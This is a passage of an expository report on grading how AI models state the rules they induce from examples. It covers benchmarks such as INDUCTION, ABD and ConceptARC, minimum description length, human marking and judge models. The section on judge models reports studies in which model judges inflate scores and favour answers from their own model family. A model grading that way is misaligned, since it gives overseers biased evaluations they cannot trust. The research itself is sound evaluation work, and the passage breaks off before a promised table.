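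Giving the models more examples than they needed made their rules worse, although extra correct examples can't mislead a learner that uses them properly. Repeating the same examples did less harm than adding new ones, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause. The models also sometimes split one rule into several. When the rule was to change *c* to *b* after *ab*, a model would give separate rules for *aab*, *bab* and *cab*. With an alphabet of *a*, *b* and *c*, these cover every case except a string that begins with *abc*. The model had almost found the rule but would get no credit for it under precision or recall. Judging how close a system came therefore requires reading its rules as well as its scores.

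### Formulas that are longer than they need to be

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses held-out cases and a limit on length. Each problem shows several small worlds of 5 to 12 objects. An object may have property P, property Q, both or neither, and two kinds of arrow, R and S, run between objects. Some objects in each world are labelled, and the system has to write one formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. The formula can't list them by name because the language has no names for individual objects, so renaming the objects would never expose a bad formula.

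In one problem the target is:

∀y (S(x, y) → ∃z (S(y, z) ∧ Q(z)))

In words, every object that *x* points to with an S-arrow also has an S-arrow to something that has Q. Batzoglou measures a formula's size in nodes, counting one for each predicate, connective and variable, and two for each quantifier with its variable. The target has 15 nodes in the benchmark's notation, which writes "if A then B" as "not A, or B". GPT-5.4 found exactly this formula. GPT-5.2 found a 70-node formula that includes a condition that *x* must not point to itself, and this formula also picked out the right objects in every world shown. On another problem with a 15-node target, GPT-5.2 wrote a correct formula of 370 nodes, which works by telling the worlds apart and treating them differently.

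A formula counts as bloated if it is more than 25 nodes larger than the target. Batzoglou reports accuracy with and without bloated formulas, and runs each successful formula on five new worlds from the same generator. The table gives results for five of the 14 models on the main set of 375 problems. "Near target size" means at most one node larger than the target. The last two columns give the share of new worlds in which the formula picked out exactly the right objects.

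| Model | Fits every world shown | Fits and is not bloated | New worlds, near target size | New worlds, longer formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 46.7% | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 19.5% | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 32.0% | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 33.9% | 93.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 18.9% | 86.8% | 20.6% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 look equally good in the first column, but GPT-5.4 is well ahead once length counts. Newer models have since replaced all five. Even at the time, conventional search programs did better on this set than the five models did. The best program solved 65.9% of the problems, with up to 30 minutes for each.

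Long formulas might fail more often than short ones because models may write them mainly on hard problems. The short group also includes exact copies of the target, which can't fail. Batzoglou addressed both issues by leaving out the exact copies and comparing formulas that different models wrote for the same problem. The short formulas matched 86.9% of the new worlds and the long ones 12.5%, and the short ones did better on 92% of the problems.

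Short formulas do better partly because there are fewer of them. Suppose a problem has 20 yes-or-no labels and a wrong formula has an even chance of matching each one. Its chance of matching all 20 is about one in a million. A lucky match is therefore very unlikely among a thousand short formulas, but there will be about a thousand among a billion long ones. A system that searches through long formulas until something fits will usually end up with one of these lucky matches.

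This reasoning assumes that the true rule is among the short formulas. In INDUCTION it always is, because Batzoglou built every target from a library of about 200 small templates. The results don't show that short rules would do as well in a domain where the true rule is complicated.

A short formula can also be wrong. One target, with 20 nodes, picks out objects that have neither P nor Q and have an R-arrow to something with P but not Q. Three models instead picked out objects that have neither P nor Q and have an S-arrow to anything. Their formulas have only 12 or 13 nodes and fit all the worlds shown. The S-arrow is another accidental attribute, and rewarding brevity here would favour the formulas that use it over the target.

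INDUCTION has two other sets of 200 problems. In the *contrastive* set, the formula must pick out exactly the labelled objects in some worlds and must not do so in others. GPT-5.2 met these conditions on 82.5% of the problems. But when Batzoglou tested the successful formulas on new worlds of the first kind, even those close in size to the target formula matched it only 7.2% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 16.7% for the best model. Too many different rules fit the original cases, so a high score was weak evidence that a model had found the intended one. In the other set, some facts are hidden, and a formula is valid if it fits under at least one way of filling them in. GPT-5.4 scored 93.5% on this set, or 64.0% when bloated formulas are not counted.

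Because the models had to write out their formulas, Batzoglou could also see how they went wrong, which a score for answers alone would not have shown. A common mistake was to replace a condition on *every* neighbour with a condition on *some* neighbour. On the problems with hidden facts where the target contained "every", 70% to 81% of the failed or bloated formulas from three models used only "some".

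### Rules for exceptions

*ABD*, a companion benchmark by Batzoglou, gives the system a general rule that has exceptions and asks for a second rule that defines them. One general rule is that any object with an R-arrow to a P-object has property Q, unless it is abnormal. Some objects in the worlds have such an arrow but lack Q. The system has to write a single formula for "abnormal" that covers all these objects in every world, without labels showing which objects the designer meant to be abnormal.

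A formula could trivially solve the task by marking every object as abnormal, so the benchmark also counts the exceptions. For each world, a solver finds the smallest number of exceptions that would repair it if they could be picked object by object. The score is how many more exceptions than this minimum the formula marks.

In a test of 11 models on 600 problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote formulas that worked on all the worlds shown 98.8% of the time, with 1.05 unnecessary exceptions per world. GPT-5.4 did so 85.2% of the time, with 0.42 unnecessary exceptions per world, but its formulas were longer, averaging 65.9 nodes against 14.7 for Opus. On five new worlds per problem, 62.2% of the formulas from Opus worked, compared with 24.8% of those from GPT-5.4. In comparisons on the same problems, formulas no longer than the designer's stayed valid on the new worlds 85% of the time, and longer ones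 28%.

This resembles the result from INDUCTION, but it is harder to interpret. A formula that marks too many objects as abnormal is more likely to cover the objects that break the rule in a new world, and the formula "everything is abnormal" is very short and never fails. Some of the advantage of short formulas may therefore come from marking too many exceptions. Among the formulas that stayed valid, the shorter ones gained 0.95 unnecessary exceptions per new world, while the longer ones gained 0.52. Batzoglou found that models could reduce the number of symbols by increasing the number of exceptions, or the reverse, so a designer who wants a simple rule has to specify which of the two should be small.

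### Putting a price on complexity

*Description length* puts both kinds of simplicity on one scale. The idea is to imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the background facts, and to count the bits in the message. The message has two parts, the rule and whatever corrections the receiver needs after applying it:

total length = length of the rule + length of the labels given the rule

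The best rule is the one with the smallest total. Jorma Rissanen introduced this principle, known as *minimum description length*, in 1978.

Suppose there are 40 trains and 1,000 allowed rules. Sending every label separately takes 40 bits. Choosing one rule out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and saying how many exceptions it has takes about 5 more, so a rule that gets every train right takes about 15 bits. If the rule gets two trains wrong, identifying them takes about 10 more bits, for a total of 25, which is still well below 40. If it gets eight wrong, the total rises to about 42 bits, and sending the labels without a rule would be shorter. The method therefore also suits cases with a few bad labels, since a good rule can have some exceptions and still shorten the message.

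Penalising length doesn't always discourage a list. Not counting punctuation, the rule about red cars has eight symbols, and each entry in the list, such as `eastbound(train0)`, has two. The list is shorter than the rule for up to three eastbound trains, equally long for four, and longer for five or more. A designer who uses length to discourage lists needs enough cases to make the list longer than the rule.

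Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, score simplicity by how many observations each hypothesis helps explain. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. Their problems describe an invented hierarchy of categories with some facts missing. In one, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. All three are rainy, and the system has to explain why. The target answer is "dalpists are rainy", which explains all three observations.

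A system could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This answer explains every observation, so it counts towards what the researchers call *weak accuracy*, but it doesn't match the target, so it fails on *strong accuracy*. The researchers also use a finer measure, quality. They count how often each hypothesis appears in the proofs of the observations, take the average, and divide it by the same average for the target. The target is a single hypothesis that appears in three proofs, so its average is 3. The three separate hypotheses appear once each, so their average is 1 and their quality is 1/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

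On trees with a single level and one missing fact, all the models tested scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. With taller trees and several missing facts, strong accuracy fell much further than weak accuracy. The gap persisted in the best models tested, GPT-5.4 and o3, which often explained every observation on the smaller trees without giving the simplest explanation. Sometimes a model just repeated an observation as its own explanation, which, like listing the trains, restates the cases instead of giving a general rule.

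To check their measure, Sun and Saparov asked three people with graduate degrees to choose the best of three explanations for each of 100 problems. The measure, which counts what a hypothesis explains, matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on word count and 33% expected by chance. The judges were told to prefer concise explanations, though, so this doesn't show that people would choose them unprompted.

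The rainy dalpists example also shows that a simple explanation can imply more than the evidence supports. "Dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, though nobody has observed a gergit. The clumsier, narrower answer implies nothing about gergits. If the rainy animals in the problem were drawn at random from all rainy animals, and a hundred more draws included no gergits, Tenenbaum's size principle would favour the narrower answer, while Sun and Saparov's measure would still favour the broader one.

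### Simple in which language?

The main objection to scoring simplicity is that the length of a rule depends on the language in which the system writes it. In the programming language Python, the three rules that fit the list puzzle from the start of this report look like this, where `x` is the list:

- the first number: `x[0]`
- the largest number: `max(x)`
- the number just before the smallest: `x[x.index(min(x))-1]`

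The first rule is the shortest, so a score for brevity would rank it above the target, "take the largest number". Python has a short form for the largest number only because its designers thought people would often need one. In a language with a one-letter command for "the number just before the smallest", the third rule would be the shortest. Goodman's "green" and "grue" raise the same problem, because which of the two needs the longer definition depends on the speaker's language.

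The usual reply comes from a theorem that Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov proved independently in the 1960s. Programs written in one general-purpose language can be run in any other by adding a translation program. The shortest description of something in one language is therefore longer than its shortest description in another by at most the length of the translator, which doesn't grow with the amount of data. With enough data, a real difference in how well two rules compress it will outweigh the choice of language.

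This is a good reply for large bodies of data, but it doesn't help much with a puzzle of three lists, where a translator would be far longer than any of the rules. More data can outweigh the translator's length only if the rival rules give different results for some of it. "Green" and "grue" both fit every emerald examined before time *t*, so until then, which one is simpler depends on the language used to write the rules.

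A test designer can still use length by fixing the language in advance and telling the system what it is. The score then clearly measures whether the system found a short rule in that language, even if another language would give a different result. It also helps to ignore small differences in length. Batzoglou's allowance of 25 nodes covers most choices of notation, such as whether the language has a symbol for "if", but still excludes a formula of 370 nodes. To decide between `x[0]` and `max(x)`, whose lengths differ by two characters, the designer should add a list such as 4, 9, 6, 1, for which the two rules give different outputs.

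## Grading rules written in ordinary language

Rules in ordinary English usually leave some decisions to the reader. For example, nobody can run "remove the top object and the bottom object" as a program without first deciding what counts as an object. Trained people can grade these rules by comparing them with the target. A *judge model*, which is a language model that grades another system's output, can do the same using a written scoring guide, or *rubric*. The designer can instead give the stated rule to a person or model that hasn't seen the cases and count how many new cases that reader gets right.

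### Human markers

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) graded several thousand rules by hand. People and three AI models had written the rules while solving puzzles from ConceptARC, a concept-based variant of ARC. The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. A *correct-intended* rule fits the example grids and uses the concept the designers intended. A *correct-unintended* rule fits the examples without using that concept, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them.

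In one puzzle, the target was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4's rule referred to "regions" instead of objects, and the markers accepted it as correct-intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. The colour numbers were arbitrary codes for presenting the grid as text, but the rule happened to fit every example, so it counted as correct-unintended. The rule from OpenAI's o3 was to remove every object of the smallest size, which was incorrect because it didn't fit all the examples.

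One member of the team classified each rule and another reviewed the decision, using the designers' rules as a reference. The team discussed doubtful rules until they reached a consensus. About 19% of people's entries with correct grids had no usable rule or were too unclear to classify.

To see how far the classes depended on the marker, four annotators independently classified 192 rules, four for each of 48 test cases. On average, two annotators chose the same class for 84.8% of the rules. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because two markers who both use one class most of the time will often coincide even if they don't read the rules. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

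κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of rules on which two markers agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each handed out classes at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators' mean kappa was 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of

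p<sub>e</sub> = (0.848 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.49

The result is approximate because both figures are averages over six pairs of annotators. Chance agreement comes to about 0.49 if, for example, both annotators call 65% of rules correct-intended, 20% correct-unintended and 15% incorrect, because 0.65² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.485. If they had used the three classes equally often, chance agreement would have been only 0.33, and the same 84.8% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.77. Kappas from two tests are therefore hard to compare unless the classes occur in similar proportions in both.

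At this level of agreement, two annotators still disagree on about 29 of the 192 rules. These disagreements largely cancel out in a system's total if they go both ways, but if one annotator is stricter about what counts as intended, the choice of annotator could change the order of two systems with close scores. A designer can guard against this by giving each annotator rules from every system, without saying which system wrote them.

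Markers can also give partial credit. Stefanova and Georgiev (2026), in *Evaluating Systematic Linguistic Reasoning in Large Language Models via Linguistics Olympiad Problems*, propose a five-level scale for puzzles in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. An explanation earns 0.75 if it identifies the core rules with minor omissions, and 0.5 if some of its rules are right but the set is incomplete or inconsistent. Experts calibrate their use of the scale in joint sessions, and the final mark is the average of their scores.

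The proposal combines the marks, giving the answers a weight of 0.7 and the explanation 0.3. This is a poor choice for a test of rules, because a system with perfect answers and no valid rule would get 0.7, while a system whose answers were all wrong could get at most 0.3, however good its rules were. Reporting the two scores separately would show how well a system does at each task.

### A judge model with a rubric

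For HERO'S JOURNEY, the text adventure with guardians and weapons, Zheng and colleagues used the language model Qwen3.5-27B as a judge. It receives the target rule and the stated rule, and gives one of three scores:

- 2 if the statement correctly captures how the attributes combine, in whatever words
- 1 if it gets the direction right but misses an important aspect
- 0 if it makes a wrong claim about the structure

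The prompt includes a sample answer for each score. The sample for a score of 1 states that both class and role matter but expresses uncertainty about how they interact. The judge must ignore differences in wording and give lower scores to answers that only describe particular cases.

Two people scored 99 of the same statements, 33 at each score level. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. They used the version for ordered scores, in which confusing 0 with 2 counts as more disagreement than confusing 0 with 1. Alpha was 0.795 between the two people, 0.84 between one of them and the judge, and 0.79 between the other and the judge. These values are not percentages and can't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.70 from ConceptARC.

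On this sample, the judge agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. That is good evidence that the judge can apply this rubric. But low scores were much more common in the full results than in the sample, and alpha depends on the mix of scores, so agreement on the full set could be lower.

The rubric is also less demanding than the question, which requires a rule precise enough for someone who hasn't seen the demonstrations to use. The reference answer leaves out particular values, so "class sets the size and role sets the colour" could earn a 2, even though a newcomer with that rule still wouldn't know which weapon to buy for a ranger. People and the judge can agree perfectly on the score for such a statement because they all use the same rubric.

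### Lenient judges and family favourites

Judge models tend to err by accepting too much. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge AI agents' work on computer tasks, judges made three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and the strongest judges made about two. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task. When a judge grades a stated rule, the closest equivalent is accepting one that leaves out a condition.

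Adding more judges does little to solve this if they share the tendency. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges were good at recognising correct outputs but poor at catching incorrect ones, and that standard voting among them was not enough to fix this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries of models helped little because the models' errors were not independent.

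Leniency does most to inflate the scores of weak systems. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right rules and 30% of wrong ones. A system whose rules are right half the time would score 62.5%, but one that is right only 20% of the time would score 43%, more than double its true rate. A designer who knows the two acceptance rates can undo the distortion:

true share = (observed share − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30)

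The designer can estimate the rates by having the judge grade a set of rules that people have already marked. *Beyond Consensus* similarly uses a calibration set to fit a regression that corrects for the bias. The designer's set should include plenty of nearly right rules, since a judge that rejects nonsense may still accept a rule with a missing condition.

The prompt also affects how lenient a judge is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs, which averaged 96.5% accuracy but differed in whether their errors were mostly acceptances or rejections. The leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the sample verdicts in the prompt. The judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus when most of the samples were acceptances, but stayed close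 to it when most were rejections. A prompt with at least as many flawed samples as good ones therefore seems safer.

Judges may also favour responses from their own model family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program could check, such as whether a response contains no commas. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

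Favouritism is hard to measure because a judge may prefer answers from its own model family when they are in fact better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing different judges on answers from the same family. Each of four families received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three.

Other results are mixed. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two families worked from a rubric and showed no clear preference for their own family. But each family had only one model, so the result can't rule out the bias in general. The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) gave judges five written criteria, and they still ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher (out of eight) than other judges did.

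Hiding who produced a response seems to reduce LLM judges' bias toward their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints, so writing style couldn't reveal who had made them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true.

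None of these studies graded stated rules. A rule is short and the judge has a target to compare it with, so there may be less room for favouritism than in medical advice. It is also easy to choose a judge from a model family that isn't being tested. In HERO'S JOURNEY, Qwen3.5-27B was both the judge and one of the models tested. Zheng and colleagues note that it received some of the lowest scores, which suggests that any favouritism was small, though another judge could have scored it even lower.

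### A reader who has not seen the cases

*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) turned ARC into a two-person game. A *describer* saw the example grids and wrote instructions. A *builder* saw only the instructions and a new input grid, and had to draw the output. Describers first had to solve the puzzle from their own instructions. They succeeded about 75% of the time, and the researchers discarded the instructions that failed. Builders then drew the right grid about half the time.

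In the dataset, called LARC (Language-complete ARC), at least one description led a builder to the right grid for 354 of the 400 puzzles, or 88%. This shows that people can put most ARC transformations into words, but it is a poor guide to how well a typical description works, because a puzzle needed only one success and describers could read earlier descriptions that had passed the check. The builders' success rate is closer to a typical result, though a wrong grid could be the fault of the describer or the builder.

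The successful descriptions told the builder what to look for or how to check the result about as often as they gave a procedure. A marker who compared them with a one-line target might give no credit for this guidance, although it helps a reader who can't see the examples.

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) replaced the builder with a language model. They used 24 tasks, such as making a word plural or rewriting a sentence in formal language. A model saw five examples of a task and wrote an instruction. Another copy of a model, the reader, then received the instruction and a new input, without the examples. The instruction's *execution accuracy* is the reader's average score on 100 held-out cases. With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as the reader, instructions written by people scored 66.4, those written by InstructGPT itself scored 43.6, and those written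 by the original GPT-3 scored 6.5.

The researchers also compared the instructions with human-written ones using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. GPT-3 often produced empty instructions such as "Write an output for every input". These received some credit for resembling an instruction, but usually failed when the reader tried to use them.

Readers introduce errors of their own. For plurals, InstructGPT often wrote an instruction to add "s" to each word. The reader had already learned English plurals and turned "life" into "lives" anyway, so an inaccurate rule got credit for a right answer. For opposites, the most common instruction was "Reverse the input". A person might have guessed that this meant reversing the meaning, but the reader spelled the words backwards. When the task was to put sentences into the passive, GPT-3's irrelevant phrase "The friend wrote the following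 output:" led the reader to produce passive sentences often enough that GPT-3 outscored InstructGPT.

A designer can detect the last problem by giving the reader an irrelevant instruction and recording the resulting score as a baseline. Invented material helps with the first problem, because a reader can't correct a rule about "wudsy" objects from memory. Designers should also use several readers, not only the model that wrote the rule, because that model may interpret the rule the same way it did when writing it.

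Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They had one model label texts according to a hidden instruction, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw the labelled texts and tried to reconstruct the instruction. The first model then applied the reconstruction to new texts, and the researchers compared the labels with those from the original instruction. They preferred this to comparing the two instructions directly because a model can use words from the labelled examples to write an instruction that sounds right without being able to apply it.

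Across 1,200 concepts, the easiest to pass on were those that depended on local patterns. Concepts tied to identity or social groups, such as "comic voice", were much harder, even though people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts the models struggled with. So when a reader fails, the writer may still have learned the concept, but it may be hard to put into words for that reader.

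### One puzzle graded three ways

The following illustration is invented, and so are its grades. The system sees four messages, each labelled "yes" or "no":

- "Please send the report by Friday." → yes
- "Can you return the keys by Monday?" → yes
- "The office closes on Friday." → no
- "Please water the plants." → no

The target rule is that the message asks the reader to do something by a stated time. The held-out messages are:

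- "Book the room before noon tomorrow." → yes
- "Please sign the form by 3 June." → yes
- "Could you feed the cat by Tuesday?" → yes
- "The train leaves at noon." → no
- "Remember to lock the door." → no
- "Sam finished the slides by Thursday." → no

Four systems each state a different rule. The human marker grades the rules using the ConceptARC classes, the judge model grades them using the 0 to 2 rubric, and the reader applies each rule to the six held-out messages.

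| Stated rule | Human marker | Judge model | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: "There is some time pressure." | Unclear | 0 or 1 | Probably 5 of 6 |
| Too narrow: "It asks you to do something by a named day of the week." | Correct-unintended | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Too broad: "It asks you to do something." | Incorrect | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Correct: "It requests an action and gives a deadline." | Correct-intended | 2 | 6 of 6 |

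All three methods put the correct rule first, but they rank the narrow and broad rules differently. The marker ranks the narrow rule higher because it fits all four original messages, whereas the broad rule wrongly gives "yes" for watering the plants. The judge gives both a 1, since each contains part of the target. The reader does better with the broad rule than with the narrow one, because the broad rule fails only on locking the door, while the narrow rule misses the deadlines at noon and on 3 June.

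The reader does well with the vague rule, filling in the missing details with common sense and misjudging only the message about the train. If the designer replaced the messages about the train and Sam with two more requests without deadlines, the vague rule would score 6 of 6, matching the correct rule. The broad rule would fall to 3 of 6, no better than answering "yes" every time. The reader's score depends heavily on which near misses the designer includes.

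Grading the parts of a rule separately would show how the narrow and broad rules differ. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) graded rules about attributes with low, medium and high levels this way. It checked whether a model had found the relevant attributes, the right levels of each and, if the rule specified it, the number of conditions an object must meet. Models often included irrelevant attributes and allowed too many levels, errors that a single mark for the whole rule would have hidden. In the message puzzle, the parts are the request and the deadline. Both rules include the request, but the broad rule omits the deadline and the narrow rule restricts it to weekdays.

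### Cost, and when to use each method

Human marking is the most expensive method for a large test. Beger and colleagues classified rules from 5,760 model responses and about 2,500 from people. If a marker and a reviewer each spent one minute on every rule, that would take about 270 hours, or roughly $5,500 at the $20 an hour that Zheng and colleagues paid their annotators. The ConceptARC team say their procedure would be difficult to scale up. People are still the best choice for a small test, for deciding whether an unexpected rule is valid, and for checking the other methods.

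Grading with a judge model takes only one run per rule, plus a sample that people have marked. At a minute per item, two people could mark 99 rules for less than $100. A judge model suits a large test with a clear target and a detailed rubric, but is less suitable for ranking systems whose scores are a few points apart, especially if one of them is from the same model family as the judge.

Grading a rule by having a reader apply it requires new cases with known answers, and the reader must attempt every case with every rule. For one model, Honovich and colleagues' design requires 24 × 100 × 100 = 240,000 runs, compared with 2,400 for a judge that reads each instruction once. Human readers cost more per attempt. Acquaviva and colleagues kept the cost of LARC to $3,667 by using an algorithm to choose which descriptions to give to more builders, and estimated that collecting 20 annotations for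 every puzzle would have cost at least $10,800. This method is most useful when the rule is meant to help someone do a task, or when correct rules can take so many forms that a reference answer would be misleading.

If the budget allows, a designer can run both a judge and a reader on every rule and have people grade the rules on which the two disagree. People should also grade a random sample of the rest, because a lenient judge and a resourceful reader can both pass the same vague rule.

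## Comparing stated rules with answers

A designer who has marked both the answer and the stated rule can compare the two marks. Suppose that in the list puzzle, where the target rule is "take the largest number", the held-out list is 4, 9, 6, 1. A response can then fall into any of four cells:

| | States the target rule | States another rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "Take the largest number", 9 | "Take the largest of the first three", 9 |
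| Wrong answer | "Take the largest number", 6 | "Take the first number", 4 |

When both are right, the simplest explanation is that the system found the rule and used it.

When a system answers correctly but states a rule other than the target, the result is harder to interpret. The system may have used its stated rule, which gives the same answers as the target rule on this list. It may have copied from a similar example without using a rule. Or it may have learned the target rule without being able to put it into words, as people sometimes do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants had to predict an AI system's outputs. Of the 14 who described its decision rule correctly, 12 predicted with at least 80% accuracy, but other participants predicted accurately without describing the rule correctly.

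When a system states the target rule but gives a wrong answer, this suggests that it had trouble applying the rule, as when Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for a word problem and then miscalculated. Alternatively, the system may have recited a plausible rule that it didn't use.

When the stated rule and the answer are both wrong, the designer can check whether the answer follows from the rule. The answer 4 follows from "take the first number", so the system applied its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) divides such rules into two kinds, using programs that reproduce wrong answers to ARC tasks. A *partial-match* program fits some of the examples but not all. In one task, the target was to select the least common object, and the most frequent wrong answer came from selecting the rightmost object. That rule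 fits only the first two examples, so a solver who used it overlooked some of the evidence. An *alternative rule* fits every example but still gives the wrong test grid, so a solver who used one may not have overlooked any evidence.

### An early gap between rules and answers

*MIRAGE*, a 2024 dataset, tests rules and answers separately. In its puzzles, a hidden rule turns one short list of numbers into another. One rule replaces each of the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, so 3, 4, 7 becomes 11, 11, 7. Models saw five examples and had to either state the rule or transform a new list. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o correctly transformed 68% of the new lists but stated only 41% of the rules. Claude 3.5 scored 79% and 44%. If both tests used the same puzzles, GPT-4o must have given a right answer but a wrong rule on at least 27% of them.

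GPT-4o may score lower on rules than on answers because rules are harder to get right. To test this, the researchers changed one example in each puzzle so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's score fell by 74% on rules and by 77% on answers, so its answers depended on the examples about as much as its rules did. This makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation for the gap, but stating a rule may still be harder than using one. In another experiment, the researchers first showed GPT-4o five worked examples of the task. Its score for rules rose from 46% to 63%, while its score for answers stayed at 76%. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from not knowing how to state a rule in the form the test required.

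Copying from similar examples explains some of the rest. GPT-4o got 84% of the answers right on lists of five numbers when every example was close to the test list, and 49% when none was.

### The rules behind ConceptARC grids

In a study of ConceptARC first posted in October 2025, Beger and colleagues asked models for the rule and the answer in the same response, so that each rule could be matched with its answer, which separate totals don't allow. ConceptARC has 160 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", each with three test grids. The researchers treated each grid as a separate task, for 480 in total. They gave the tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, once as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and once as images. The results below come from runs at medium reasoning effort in which the models could write and run Python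 code.

The markers' three classes depend only on whether a rule fits the examples and uses the intended concept, so a correct-unintended rule can come with a right or a wrong test grid. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule sorted the shapes partly by colour number and gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the task was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by number and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid.

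On text, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended (20.9%) or incorrect (6.3%). The other 72.7% came with the intended rule, so o3 got both the grid and the rule right on at most about 55% of the tasks (0.756 × 0.727).

The table gives the full comparison for each model, calculated in the same way. "Other rule" covers unintended and incorrect rules, and the last column covers missing or unclear ones. All figures are percentages of the 480 tasks, and one row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

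| Model and input | Right grid, intended rule | Right grid, other rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, other rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 55 | 21 | 2 | 21 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 44 | 17 | 2 | 36 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 44 | 10 | 13 | 26 | 7 |
| o3, images | 20 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5 | 1 | 19 | 73 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 4 | 3 | 10 | 69 | 14 |

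Answer accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rules on text tasks and understates it on image tasks. With images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the tasks but drew the right grid on only 29.2%. Gemini stated the rule on 23.5% and drew the right grid on 5.8%, so someone who saw only its grids would have missed most of the rules it had found. The main cause seems to be that the models misread the images. The markers found signs of this in 49% of o3's image tasks and 77% of Gemini's, such as getting the size of the grid wrong.

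Some of Claude's grids on text were marked wrong only because of their format, such as having slashes between the rows. Accepting them would have raised Claude's score from 55.0% to 59.2%.

These comparisons would mean little if the stated rules were unrelated to the models' grids, so the markers checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, whether or not the grid was correct. It did in over 90% of the cases they checked. On text, the figure ranged from 92.4% for Claude to 98.1% for o3. This is good evidence that the rules and grids are related, but showing that a rule produced its grid takes a different kind of test.

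The researchers ran 48 of the text tasks three times without Python. Each model's overall rates stayed about the same, but its rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the tasks. Disagreement between markers accounts for some of this variation, but the table is still a better guide to how often a model finds the intended rule than to which puzzles it understands.

### How well do people do?

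About 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 27% of o3's. The human data come from an experiment in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), which introduced the puzzles. Participants described their solution only after getting the grid right, so there are no rules for people's incorrect grids.

Leaving out the 19% of correct grids that had no usable rule raises the figure from 7% to 9%. If all the missing or unclear rules had been wrong, the figure would have been 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, because people who don't write a clear explanation may still have understood the puzzle. But Moskvichev and colleagues had also excluded 55 of their 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, which probably removed some poor rules before anyone classified them.

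People got the grid right and stated the intended rule on at least 54% of the tasks (0.73 × 0.74), about the same as o3's 55%. But o3 produced many more right grids with some other rule than people did, and answer accuracy doesn't distinguish these from right grids with the intended rule.

### Newer models

All three models are now well out of date. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five newer models, mostly at low reasoning effort. They used the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new tasks they wrote themselves, called P-ARC. The models drew the test grid in one conversation and wrote the rule as a Python program in another. The researchers ran each program on the original examples, the test grid and about 300 further cases. The table gives the percentages of correct grids and correct programs, averaged over two runs.

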